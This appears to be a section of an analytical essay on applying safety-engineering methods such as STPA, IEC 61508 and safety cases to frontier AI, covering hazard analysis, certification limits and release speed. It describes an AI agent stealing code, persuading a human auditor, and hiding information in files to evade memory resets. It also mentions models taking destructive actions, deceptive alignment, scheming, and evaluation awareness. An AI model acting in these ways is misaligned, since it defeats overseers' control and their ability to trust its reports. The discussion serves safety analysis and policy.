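Khlaaf and Myers West reject the idea that misuse puts AI outside established practice. They write that people have long worried about the misuse of new technology, citing nuclear proliferation and the use of software for cybercrime. They also list security-informed safety, which considers safety and deliberate attack together, among the properties safety-critical systems must have.

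Their examples show that misuse is an old problem, but not that safety engineers deal with it. Governments try to prevent nuclear proliferation through treaties, inspections and controls on materials, and a safety case for a reactor does not replace any of these. Shlegeris could reasonably answer that this is his point. The examples also leave out the possibility that the model itself is the opponent, because Khlaaf and Myers West consider claims about the autonomy of AI models speculative. That view is harder to maintain after 2026. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and studies of its internal workings indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive. Such behavior is a different hazard from random failure, though it is not evidence of hostile aims.

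Khlaaf and Myers West have better support for their claim that engineers often have to adapt their methods to new hazards. McDermid and colleagues describe several such changes. Around 1950, safety engineers concentrated on failures such as a structure giving way or a chemical process overheating. From the 1980s, they developed ways to reduce failures related to software. When autonomous vehicles arrived, they began to ask whether a system is safe when it works as intended, which they had tended to assume.

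A dangerous AI capability has no exact counterpart in this vocabulary. McDermid and colleagues examined Google DeepMind's critical capability levels and thought they were best understood as "particular risks" rather than hazards or failure modes. A particular risk is a failure with far-reaching consequences, and the standard example is an aircraft engine that breaks apart and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. A model that could greatly speed up AI research could also be a common cause of other risks, since it could produce further dangerous capabilities. McDermid and colleagues admit that their field is struggling to adapt quickly enough even to AI in self-driving cars.

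### A control-loop analysis of an AI agent

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is one of the methods engineers developed for hazards other than broken parts. *Who Analyses the Analyser* (2026) traces it to an accident model by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in which most accidents in complex, software-intensive systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control. In 2023, Khlaaf proposed using STPA for AI.

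During a fellowship at GovAI, Mylius applied STPA to a scenario in which an AI company uses a language model agent to run research experiments (*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, 2025). The agent can edit files and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. The danger is that the agent will send the company's secret code to outsiders.

The analysis had four stages:

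1. **Losses and hazards.** Mylius listed six losses that the company would want to avoid and chose one, the unauthorised loss of intellectual property. From a list of 18 hazards, he selected the one in which the agent sends sensitive data outside the company. Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint, in this case that the agent must not send such data.
2. **The control structure.** He drew a diagram of everyone and everything that gives commands, what they control, and what feedback they receive. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent. The pressure trip is a very small control structure, with a logic unit that commands a valve and a sensor that provides feedback.
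3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each command, he considered whether it could cause a hazard by being absent, by being given, by coming at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or by lasting too long or too short a time. Someone might fail to shut the agent down during a theft, shut it down when there was no theft, act too late, or keep it off longer than necessary.
4. **Loss scenarios.** He then worked out how an unsafe action could come about and what would allow it to happen.

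Mylius followed four unsafe actions through to the end.

| Unsafe control action | Loss scenario | Contributing causes |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards team shuts the agent down too late | The team sees an attempted theft but gives way to pressure to finish urgent research | Security staff lack the authority to overrule research managers |
| A command to clear the agent's memory does not work | A software bug leaves some of the memory in place | Nobody checks that the memory has gone |
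| A human auditor approves malicious work | The agent has persuaded the auditor that the work is trustworthy | The agent can communicate with the auditor, and nobody gives a second opinion |
| The agent stores information in files between memory resets | It makes small changes to files that it is allowed to edit | The checks do not look for patterns of small, frequent edits |

These causes lie in the company's organisation and staff as well as its software. A capability test of the model would not reveal that security staff lack authority or that nobody verifies a memory reset. The persuaded auditor and hidden notes scenarios both involve an adversary, an agent working against the company, and Mylius could analyse it without knowing how the model works inside. This weakens Shlegeris's argument as a reason for skipping hazard analysis.

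Mylius concluded that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. The study does not show how often that would happen, because no second team analysed the same scenario without STPA. He based the scenario on a published sketch of a safety case, which was not meant to be exhaustive, and had no data from a real developer. He also took the hazards from a threat model that he assumed already existed. The exercise therefore shows that STPA can trace the causes of a known hazard, but not that it would find a catastrophic hazard that nobody had thought of. The exercise produced no probabilities, and Mylius thinks expert judgement may be the best available method when data is scarce and the potential harm is severe.

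Mylius recommends a trial at an AI company, with one or two people working on a single threat model. He also wants developers to name their hazard analysis method in their frameworks. When he wrote, the frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but no systematic method. He accepts that a developer worried about a few specific catastrophes should concentrate on those before trying to cover everything.

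Applying the old method unchanged may not be enough. *Who Analyses the Analyser* adapts STPA to a hazard analysis tool built on a language model. The adapted version identified hazards that, according to the paper, the classical version never finds. These hazards include a call to the model that the software does not log and a tampered system description that steers the analysis.

### The York argument on deception and weapons

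Feakins, Habli and Morgan, also at York, outlined a safety case for two of the hazards that frontier AI researchers fear most: deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others, and the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Feakins and colleagues accept that increasingly advanced AI presents "new kinds of hazardous events". They suggest that what AI researchers call a threat model corresponds roughly to a hazardous event in existing safety standards.

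They used goal structuring notation, a type of diagram common in British military aviation. The diagram starts with the overall claim that the AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below it are claims that the developer has controlled each of the two hazardous events. The argument for each of these claims covers development, deployment, and the time after deployment. Every lower-level claim needs evidence, such as test results or a record of what went into the training data. A reader can follow the diagram from the overall claim down to the evidence and see where something is missing.

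For weapons, they also give a simple example of how to reduce the risk:

1. The developer first asks whether it can eliminate the hazard. The model's knowledge comes partly from its training data, which is too large for the developer to remove every relevant fact.
2. The developer then reduces the risk by training the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. This training is imperfect.
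3. To reduce the remaining risk, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers.
4. A named risk owner decides whether to accept what is left, including side effects. Training on human feedback can, for instance, make a model more inclined to flatter its users.

A developer could follow these steps today without a complete theory of how models work, and doing so would answer part of the complaint that developers look for evidence only at release. Feakins and colleagues expect many of their own field's quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI. They also say that one of the biggest obstacles is the lack of industry standards from which to derive detailed safety requirements.

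The outline does not show that any actual model is safe, because its evidence comes from published research rather than from the records of one system. Deceptive alignment also remains less clearly defined than the weapons hazard. For a similar hazard, scheming, Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced the measured rate from over 10% to under 1%. They say that a developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. But the rate was measured in tests, and evaluation awareness could make it lower than the rate in actual use. The notation would help a reviewer find this weakness but not fix it.

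Catastrophic harm also causes a problem for the usual measure of risk, probability multiplied by severity, because even a negligible chance of ending humanity would appear to make the risk infinite. Feakins and colleagues respond with the British rule that a risk must be reduced unless the cost of doing so would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But that rule applies only to risks below an upper limit, and someone would first have to set that limit for catastrophes caused by AI.

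### New hazards and the standard of proof

Critics can accept nearly everything that Shlegeris and Karnofsky say about hazards. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves write that AI poses "an intractable number of risks" compared with earlier technologies, because its behaviour is not deterministic. But they do not think new hazards justify weaker proof of safety. They argue that engineers must change their analysis to cover a new way of causing harm, but that an additional death is no more acceptable when its cause is new.

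This position is clearest where a threshold already exists, as in a hospital or a weapons system. There is no agreed threshold to preserve for an engineered pandemic or a model that escapes its developer.

Shlegeris associates safety cases with a level of caution that he usually takes to mean a chance below 1% that a developer's AI systems escape in their first year of deployment. The offshore criterion that Lundteigen reports, one failure of a main safety function in 10,000 years, is about 100 times stricter, although an escaped model could do far more damage than a blocked escape route on an oil platform. Shlegeris thinks developers will probably fall short of even the 1% standard.

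Another participant in the thread, William_S, doubted that an AI safety case would ever be as reliable as the calculations showing that the first atomic bomb test was unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. He expected companies to weigh the benefits of a release along with the risks, and wanted them to do so through careful argument instead of "CEO vibes". Shlegeris agreed that relying on vibes would be unacceptable. He also expected companies to make some deployments with a more than 5% chance of disaster, and thought he might support such a decision under extreme pressure, for example if another country were a month away from invading with a robot army. William_S replied that he would first want several sources to confirm that the army existed, and would want diplomacy and sabotage to have failed.

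Strong proof is difficult to obtain because the hazards are new. But Shlegeris's reason for going ahead without it is competition, which would put the same pressure on a developer even if the hazards were familiar.

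## The reply that existing standards could certify no general-purpose model

If strong proof of safety is so hard to obtain for a frontier model, a defender of the frameworks can turn that difficulty against the critics:

1. The critique demands that developers certify frontier models to established safety standards.
2. No general-purpose model could pass.
3. The demand therefore means that nobody may deploy one, even to summarise emails.
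4. Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion, so the demand must be wrong.

In other words, the critique proves too much, because it leads to a conclusion that most of its supporters would reject.

This version of the argument is mostly a reconstruction. Its second step has been published, but chiefly by safety engineers. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the traditional approach is difficult to apply to foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Karnofsky made a similar point when he wrote that AI had no high-assurance programmes on which to base standards. Khlaaf and Myers West report a milder objection from AI companies, that checks before deployment are overly burdensome.

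IEC 61508, the general standard behind the pressure trip, is a good test of the first two steps.

### Taking a language model through IEC 61508

Whether IEC 61508 applies to a language model depends on how the model is used. According to IEC (2010), the standard's software part covers software that belongs to a safety-related system or that someone uses to develop one. A public chatbot does not protect any equipment, so it falls outside the standard and its developer needs no certificate to release it. The same model would fall within the scope if a plant used it to decide when to close a valve, or if a programmer used it to write the code for a trip. Step 1 of the argument therefore sets a stricter requirement than the standard does.

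If the assessor carries on anyway, the next stage is hazard analysis. A HAZOP team needs drawings of a particular plant, but a general-purpose model may be used both to draft contracts and to answer a paramedic's questions. Even a simple component is hard to analyse when engineers do not know where it will be used. The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, allows suppliers to analyse a "safety element out of context". McDermid and colleagues describe an attempt to do this for a flat electric motor. One carmaker might fit a motor to each wheel and another might fit a single motor to the rear axle. The analysis had to cover every arrangement, which they found more complex than analysing an actual design. The motor had only a few possible arrangements, far fewer than the uses people can think of for a language model.

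Without a hazard analysis, the assessor cannot set a SIL. The assessor could treat refusal as the safety function, with "decline to help build a biological weapon" in place of "close the inlet valve". That would require knowing how often such attacks would succeed if the model never refused, which nobody has established, and how often society would tolerate one, which no authority has set. Choosing SIL 4 as a precaution would not help, because the frequency of attacks would still be unknown after dividing it by 10,000.

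The software stages assume that people designed the program's behaviour. Developers write requirements, divide the program into modules, specify and code each module, then test the results against each level of the specification. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* follows one requirement, that the software must trip a reactor on high pressure, through these levels down to the pressure sensor and the rack, card and channel to which it is wired. An assessor can trace the requirement through each level. A language model has no module for a given requirement, because training spreads its behaviour across billions of weights. The standard also gives programming advice, such as avoiding features that are hard to verify. The code that runs the model could follow this advice, but that would reveal little about the behaviour the weights produce.

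The standard's software tables mark AI as "not recommended" above SIL 1 and give no recommendation either way at SIL 1, according to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at the chipmaker. In Lundteigen's account of the standard's terms, "not recommended" means that the standard strongly advises against a technique, but a developer can still use it and should justify the choice. The entry also appears to concern only the use of AI to correct faults in a control system. It dates from 2010, long before today's language models, so it is weak evidence about them in either direction.

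The standard has an informal scale of rigour for verification, which The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023) reproduces in its guide for assessors.

| Level of rigour | What it requires | Examples | Minimum recommended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | No objective acceptance criteria, or only limited ones | Field trials, black-box tests based on judgement | SIL 1 and SIL 2 |
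| R2 | Objective criteria that can give high confidence | Tests that measure how much of the software they cover | SIL 3, where available |
| R3 | Systematic reasoning that the software has the required property | Formal proof | SIL 4, which calls for the highest rigour available |

Most red-teaming would probably count as R1. On this scale alone, that could be enough for SIL 1 or SIL 2, so the standard is more lenient than step 2 of the argument suggests. The guide also lets developers replace a listed technique with another that meets the spirit of the standard, if the assessor finds it appropriate. SIL 3 is much harder to reach. Testers of aircraft software can measure how thoroughly their tests exercise the program's decisions, but there is no accepted measure of how much of a language model's behaviour a set of prompts covers.

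A developer could arrange the last stage, independent assessment, today. At SIL 1, the assessor can be one person who has not worked on the relevant activities. SIL 4 requires an independent organisation, which can belong to the same company if it has separate management and resources. But the assessor has to examine the hazard study, the safety requirements and the SIL calculation, and a general-purpose model on its own has none of these. The application therefore stops at the hazard analysis, well before anyone has to explain how a neural network works.

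### The arithmetic of failure-free tests

Since the design offers so little evidence, a developer might hope to rely on testing. The standard allows for something similar. Its final part, published in Britain as BSI's *BS EN 61508-7:2010* (2010), includes an annex on a probabilistic approach to existing software.

The basic calculation is short. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To show with 95% confidence that the true failure probability is below p, a tester needs enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

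(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

| Failure probability to rule out | Where this target comes from | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Upper limit of SIL 2 | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Upper limit of SIL 3 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | The trip on the example tank | About 6,000 |
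| 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit of SIL 4 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in a billion per hour | The most severe aircraft failures | About 3 billion hours |

After a single failure, a tester can still rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, but needs about 47,000 trials in total. Testing to the aircraft target is impractical in any case, because a thousand machines running day and night would need more than 340 years to complete 3 billion hours.

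A language model can be put through 30,000 trials fairly easily, since a computer can send the prompts and another model can grade the answers. But the model may fail long before the trials are finished. McDermid and colleagues contrast traditional safety engineering, which may allow no more than one unsafe failure in a million operations, with evaluations in which tens of percent of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) succeeded. If one in five succeeds, a tester can expect a failure within about five attempts. They add that whether such a rate is acceptable depends on how people will use the model, which the frameworks mostly leave out.

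Passing would not prove much unless the trials resembled real use. The formula assumes that the tester draws each trial independently from the same population of situations that the system will face. That is reasonable for a pressure trip, because it always responds to rising pressure in the same tank. Nobody knows the equivalent population for a general-purpose model, and it changes as people find new uses. The trials may also not be independent. If a tester writes 30,000 prompts by rewording 300 questions, they may learn little more than they would from 300 trials.

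Hostile use breaks the assumption that test trials represent real use. Suppose that one phrasing in a million gets past a model's safeguards. A random test of 30,000 phrasings would miss it 97% of the time, and the developer could then report a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. An attacker who found that phrasing would succeed every time and could share it with others. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, can also make the trials unrepresentative.

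Popular models get far more use than any laboratory could simulate, but this experience would be hard to use for certification. Lundteigen reports that Exida, a certification company, suggests 30 million hours of operation across at least ten applications before a manufacturer calls a device proven in use. A thousand devices would reach that total in 3.4 years, and a widely used chatbot could reach it much sooner. But the hours count only if someone has recorded the failures reliably, and a person who gets help with a weapon will not report it. Developers also release new versions often, and each upgrade can invalidate the earlier records.

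### Standards for AI in safety functions

Standards bodies have started writing rules for AI in safety functions. The main international document is a technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), better known as TR 5469. Standards Australia's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), an identical national edition, lists the three arrangements that the report covers: AI that performs a safety function, a conventional safety function that protects people from equipment controlled by AI, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. An annex discusses how IEC 61508 applies. But a technical report gives only information and guidance, so nobody can certify a product to it.

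ISO and IEC have been working on a successor that sets requirements, TS 22440, which was still a draft in 2025. ISO published PAS 8800, a specification on safety and AI for road vehicles, in December 2024. These documents cover AI in equipment or vehicles and do not provide a way to certify a language model on its own.

Engineers can argue for safety without a detailed standard. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British professional body, says that AI methods differ so much from those in conventional standards that there is a "gap" in showing compliance, which developers have to fill with alternative safety arguments. British authorities normally expect companies to follow standards for well-established technologies, but where none exist, a company can argue from first principles. The IET recommends a precautionary approach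 where the consequences could be severe and uncertainty remains. It also says that people should use an AI system only in the environments and contexts it has been validated for.

This flexibility is much older than frontier AI. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Regulators began to set goals and let companies decide how to reach them, partly because detailed rules could become outdated in industries that change quickly. The offshore oil and gas industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles, also requires a safety case but leaves the methods largely open.

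The reply therefore overstates the demand in step 1. The critics ask for assurance, and certification to a detailed standard is only one way to provide it. But a company that argues from first principles still has to say what the system is for and what could go wrong, and both are hard to specify for a general-purpose model.

### Certifying a use instead of a model

Khlaaf and Myers West want safety-critical and defence systems to meet established risk thresholds. They do not ask for the model itself to be certified, so their position does not rule out deploying general-purpose models. If a targeting system or clinical adviser used such a model, an assessor would judge that system in its setting, as in their aviation example. A company that used the same model to draft newsletters would have no safety function to certify.

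On this view, the demand excludes critical uses that nobody has shown to be safe but does not restrict most other deployment. Khlaaf and Myers West cite such a limit from the US Navy, whose chief information officer said that commercial models had inherent security vulnerabilities and were "not recommended for operational use cases". Sailors could follow that advice and still use a chatbot for office work.

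The setting matters as much for a machine with a single design. McDermid and colleagues imagine the same humanoid robot in a care home and in a factory. A certificate for the robot alone would cover neither use, because each needs different protections. In the care home, the robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can apply. In the factory, maintenance staff are most at risk, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach.

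A defined use can even allow for a component that nobody fully understands. Suppose a plant puts a language model in charge of the outlet valve on the example tank and keeps the conventional trip. With the old controller, the trip was allowed to fail on at most 0.05% of demands. If the model let the pressure exceed the design limit once every two years instead of once every five, dividing the tolerable frequency by the new one would give 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. The trip would then be allowed to fail on at most 0.02% of demands, which is still within SIL 3. The engineers would need to know how often the model lets the pressure rise too far, but not why. They would also have to make sure that the model could not change the trip's limit or disable its valves. TR 5469 describes this arrangement, in which a conventional safety function guards equipment controlled by AI.

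The model's developer would still have work to do. Bloomfield and Rushby compare software to the metal in an aircraft part. Buyers expect the metal to be of high quality whatever the part is for, and they expect software to come from a disciplined process with proper testing and version control. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking which general claims about a foundation model would be most useful to the companies that build on it. McDermid and colleagues would like developers to describe how a model typically fails, so that others can work out the effects in their own setting. For example, if a model performs worse on data unlike its training data, a carmaker could ask whether French and German road signs differ enough to cause an accident.

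The York researchers give claims about the model itself a larger role than Khlaaf and Myers West do. Habli and colleagues propose an overall safety case about the system and the people it affects. One part of that case is a separate argument about the dangerous capabilities and safeguards of a general-purpose model, supported by evaluations, audits and red-teaming.

A practical weakness of certifying particular uses is that people don't keep to them. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that users find "off-label or imaginative" uses for a system. A nurse might ask an ordinary chatbot about a dose because it is open on the screen, even if the hospital has a system certified for this. The chatbot's developer could forbid medical use in its terms, but an assessor would want to know how many people ignore the ban.

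### Weapons misuse through an ordinary product

The defender has a stronger reply when the concern is misuse. Certifying a model for particular uses works when the danger comes from those uses, as it does with a clinical adviser or a targeting system. But a person who wants help with a biological weapon can look for it in any product that gives access to a capable model, including one sold for homework. Certifying the clinical adviser would not stop this. The developer therefore has to consider the model's dangerous abilities before anyone knows how customers will use it, as frontier safety frameworks try to do.

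Habli and colleagues partly disagree, arguing that a general-purpose model cannot cause harm on its own. A non-expert who develops a biological threat with its help must also want to do harm and have the resources to act on what the model provides. This is true, but the problem remains because the developer has no control over a stranger's motives or equipment. It can control who uses the model and what the model will answer, but it gives up most of that control if it publishes the weights.

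Habli and colleagues also suggest describing the model in this example as a publicly accessible knowledge source or a search tool. The operating context can then be public access, with users who include a few attackers. A team could analyse the hazards of that context, list the routes to a weapon, and record which safeguards block each route. The developer could no longer say that it cannot start because the uses are unknown.

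The team would still lack a tolerable frequency for the catastrophe and trials that represent a determined attacker, though it has the equivalents of both for the tank. A developer could avoid both problems by showing that its model cannot give meaningful help, but McDermid and colleagues doubt that such an argument can be strong when nobody fully understands the model. For the tank, a simple trip can compare the pressure with a fixed limit. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such guards where checking a result is easier than producing it, but deciding whether a long answer about virology would help an attacker may take as much expertise as writing it.

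A narrower form of the reply therefore has some force. No existing standard specifies when the public release of a model with weapons-related abilities is safe enough. Sector regulators cannot fill the gap either. McDermid and colleagues point out that a maritime authority can judge a system that plans voyages, but has neither the legal power nor the staff to deal with risks outside shipping. They propose that national AI regulators take responsibility for the direct uses of general-purpose models and for dangers that span sectors. Khlaaf and Myers West also allow for general release, since they say that an assessment must address either specific uses or "deployment given a range of determined risk thresholds". Someone would first have to determine those thresholds, and they want public institutions to do it.

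### Accepting the no-deployment conclusion

The objection that existing standards could certify no general-purpose model persuades only people who think some such models should pass. Collman and colleagues come close to accepting that none should. They write that an AI industry unable to match what older and less dangerous industries achieve is "clearly not equipped to proceed safely" with its most advanced models. They see the industry's failure to meet the standards as a reason to stop rather than a flaw in the standards.

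Collman and colleagues answer the objection that society usually lets a new technology spread before anyone works out how to make it safe. People drove mass-produced cars for more than fifty years before the invention of the three-point seat belt, and many died as a result. Collman and colleagues think society could tolerate this because car crashes, however numerous, would never end civilisation. They believe frontier AI could cause human extinction, which might leave no chance to learn from the accident. Readers who consider extinction very unlikely will find this less convincing, although the paper also argues that smaller catastrophes would justify better risk management.

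Their conclusion differs from the one in step 3. They worry about developing more powerful models, and a deployment certificate would come too late if training or internal use were already dangerous. Instead of IEC 61508, they propose weighing total risk against expected benefit, which would not necessarily require anyone to withdraw an existing email assistant.

None of the main critics demands that every general-purpose model obtain a conventional safety certificate before anyone may use it, though the reply does defeat that demand. The reply can also be used against developers. If nobody can certify a model as safe for every use, its developer cannot, as Khlaaf and Myers West have been saying, justifiably claim that it is safe for every use.

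Most of the critique does not depend on certification. A developer can keep a hazard log for public access to its model, state how much risk it will accept, explain who chose that level, and have people outside the development team judge its safety case. IEC 61508 already recommends that kind of independence at SIL 1, its lowest level.

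## The reply that assurance is slower than model releases

The argument from speed is that AI developers do not have time to produce a hazard log, justify a level of acceptable risk and obtain an independent judgement of the safety case. Established assurance takes years, while the leading model changes every few weeks, so a model might be obsolete before its assessors finish.

The nearest published version of this reply comes from Karnofsky, who wrote that a mature understanding of AI risks and how to reduce them "could easily take decades", as it did in other industries. He was answering people who wanted AI development to wait until risk management could give high assurance, and others who wanted regulation to wait while development continued without restrictions. He thinks both positions look less appealing and less realistic once people consider how long the wait could be. His estimate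 is of how long the whole field could take to mature, not how long it would take to assess one model.

### How long releases and assurance take

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single index of model capability. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By June 2026 the lead had changed 17 times, and the median model had held it for about seven weeks. The longest lead since GPT-4's was just over three months.

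These figures describe competition between companies, and a single developer's releases may be more frequent or less frequent. Anthropic made four releases between 9 June and 22 September 2026, on average 35 days apart. The last two, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, came 21 days apart.

The table gives some durations from aviation and nuclear power, with IEC 61508 for comparison. DO-178 is guidance for developers of aircraft software. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies software only as part of an aeroplane, so the relevant dates are those of the whole aircraft. NuScale is an American company that designs small reactors.

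| Task | Example | Time | Number of seven-week periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revising a standard | DO-178B (1992) to DO-178C (2011) | 19 years | About 140 |
| Revising a standard | IEC 61508, first edition (1998) to second (2010) | 12 years | About 90 |
| Assessing a new product | Boeing 787, from application (March 2003) to FAA certificate (August 2011) | 8 years 5 months | About 63 |
| Assessing a new product | NuScale's first reactor design, from the regulator accepting the application (March 2017) to its final safety evaluation (August 2020) | 3 years 5 months | About 26 |
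| Assessing a changed product | Boeing 737 MAX, from application (January 2012) to FAA certificate (March 2017) | 5 years 1 month | About 38 |
| Assessing a changed product | A more powerful version of NuScale's design, from acceptance (July 2023) to approval (May 2025) | 1 year 10 months | About 14 |

The gap is very large, but the rows measure different things. The time between two editions of a standard is longer than the time spent writing the new one. The aircraft figures include years of design, construction and flight tests. Only the NuScale figures measure little besides review time, and they leave out the work NuScale did before it applied.

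### Which of the delays holds up a release

Safety assurance includes writing a standard, assessing a first product and reassessing the product when it changes. Only some of this work has to happen between finishing a model and releasing it, but the argument from speed treats all of it as a single long wait.

A standard can take decades to develop without delaying any product. Aircraft makers kept certifying software under DO-178B for the 19 years before its successor appeared. Where no standard exists, British practice allows a company to argue from first principles that its product is safe. That argument still needs a target for tolerable risk, and the public decision on that target could take years or decades. This could delay the public release of a model with weapons-related abilities, because there is no existing threshold for it to meet.

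The first assessment of a product takes a long time, but much of it can run alongside development. The FAA started its work on the 787 before Boeing had finished the plane. An AI developer could likewise describe its threat models, search for hazards, choose a target and plan its tests before the final training run. It would still need the trained model to find out what that model can do and whether the safeguards hold. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, moves in this direction by calling for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

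Unlike a first assessment, reassessment has to be repeated after every significant change, so reviews pile up if each takes longer than the interval between models. NuScale's second review took a little over half as long as its first. That is a large reduction, but still far too slow for an industry whose leader changes every seven weeks. Whether assurance can keep up therefore depends mostly on how much of the previous assessment still applies to the new model.

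### Methods for reassessing a changed system

Engineers usually save time by reusing earlier evidence. IEC 61508 requires an impact analysis before a modification to identify which parts of the safety work it affects. Suppose a plant replaces the sensors in its pressure trip. A stuck outlet valve is still a hazard, the tolerable accident rate has not changed, and the failure data for the shut-off valves are still valid. Engineers need to recalculate the sensors' share of the failure probability and test the trip again, but they can reuse most of the earlier safety work.

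A new language model would allow less reuse. The developer could carry over the list of routes to a biological weapon, the acceptable level of risk and the design of the access controls from the previous model. But it would have to repeat its capability evaluations and its attempts to defeat the safeguards, because nobody can trace which behaviours further training has changed. It would also have to check whether new abilities had opened up routes missing from the old list.

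Reuse can go badly wrong, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing sought approval for the MAX as a change to an existing aeroplane, so the FAA concentrated on what was new. An international panel of aviation authorities later found that the documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS, the flight control function involved in two fatal crashes, as a complete function. The FAA had already certified the MAX, but grounded it in March 2019 and did not clear it to fly again until November 2020. Those 20 months are about 13 of the seven-week periods.

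Regulators can also approve some changes before they happen. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices that use AI submit a "predetermined change control plan" with their application. The maker describes the planned changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. A company whose software looks for tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner, provided the software still finds a stated share of tumours.

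An AI developer could use such a plan for its safeguards, for example by getting approval to retrain a classifier whenever attackers find a new way past it, as long as the new version passes a specified test. The method suits a new generation of models much less well, because the FDA's plans cover only changes that are specified in advance and leave the device's intended use the same, and the abilities of a new general-purpose model often surprise its developers.

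A safety case can include a margin for improvements. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a case in which a developer argues that its model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The developer allows for a year of progress after release in prompting the model and connecting it to other software. It also allows for further training with more than 10% of the computing power used in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage. Once improvements use up these margins, the developer must prepare a new case. Buhl and her co-authors at the Centre for the Governance of AI recommend safety cases partly because they think the method can cope with rapid change, so not everyone in frontier AI research accepts that assurance is too slow.

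The margin only helps while a model is well below the dangerous level. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the company's highest cybersecurity threshold in 2026, so OpenAI could no longer argue that the model was safe because it lacked dangerous cyber capabilities. A safety case for such a model has to rest on its safeguards or its behaviour. A new attack can suddenly undermine either, so a fixed review date suits this evidence poorly. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under European rules to consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes what a model can do, or if connecting the model to other systems increases the risk.

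Finally, Anthropic says in its policy that a developer might provide a single analysis for a broad category of models instead of a new one for each release. It publishes its own Risk Reports on a regular schedule and expects to assess similar models together if it can justify the grouping. When it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it must publish a discussion of how that model changes the analysis.

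Engineers do something comparable when they design for the worst conditions in a range and then accept anything milder. The approach depends on a clear boundary, which a developer could set by defining a category as models that score below a stated level on certain tests and run behind the same safeguards. Anthropic's policy leaves the company to judge which models are similar and which are significantly more capable. A company in a hurry has an incentive to judge its new model similar to the old ones.

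### A 30-day review in a seven-week cycle

Anthropic asks the external reviewers of a Risk Report to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a review period of the same length. The sums are simple:

- Seven weeks is 49 days, so a 30-day review takes up 61% of the cycle and leaves 19 days.
- At Anthropic's average interval of 35 days, it takes up 86%.
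- Between Anthropic's releases of 1 and 22 September, it would not have fitted at all, since it is nine days longer than the interval.
- If one report every three to six months covers all models, the review takes up between a third and a sixth of the time.

The first three figures look worse than they are, because reviews can delay every model without reducing the number released. Suppose a developer finishes a model every 49 days, on days 0, 49 and 98. If each review takes 30 days, customers get the models on days 30, 79 and 128, still 49 days apart. If models were ready every 21 days, reviews would sometimes overlap, which would require more reviewers but not fewer releases.

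The same reasoning fails for a review as long as NuScale's first. A developer with a new model every seven weeks would need about 26 reviews in progress at any time, and each model would reach the public more than three years after training, when most customers would have no use for it. The pace of releases is therefore a strong objection to a review that lasts years, but not to one that lasts a month.

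However, a month may be too short for reviewers to do much. The 30 days are for reading and commenting on a report Anthropic has already written, not for collecting the evidence behind it. The reviewers would also need the model to stay the same while they worked, but developers often adjust a model until shortly before release. Anthropic's policy avoids conflict with the release schedule by allowing releases to go ahead before the reviewers finish. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer can approve the assessment first, and Anthropic says only that it will work towards finishing external review before its board considers the report.

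### Release speed as a choice

Critics can answer that nobody forces an AI company to release a model every few weeks. In many older industries, regulators can keep a company out of the market until it has produced its evidence of safety, and Collman and colleagues want regulators to have similar power over AI developers. On this view, companies chose the seven weeks themselves, so it can't excuse them from checks that would take longer.

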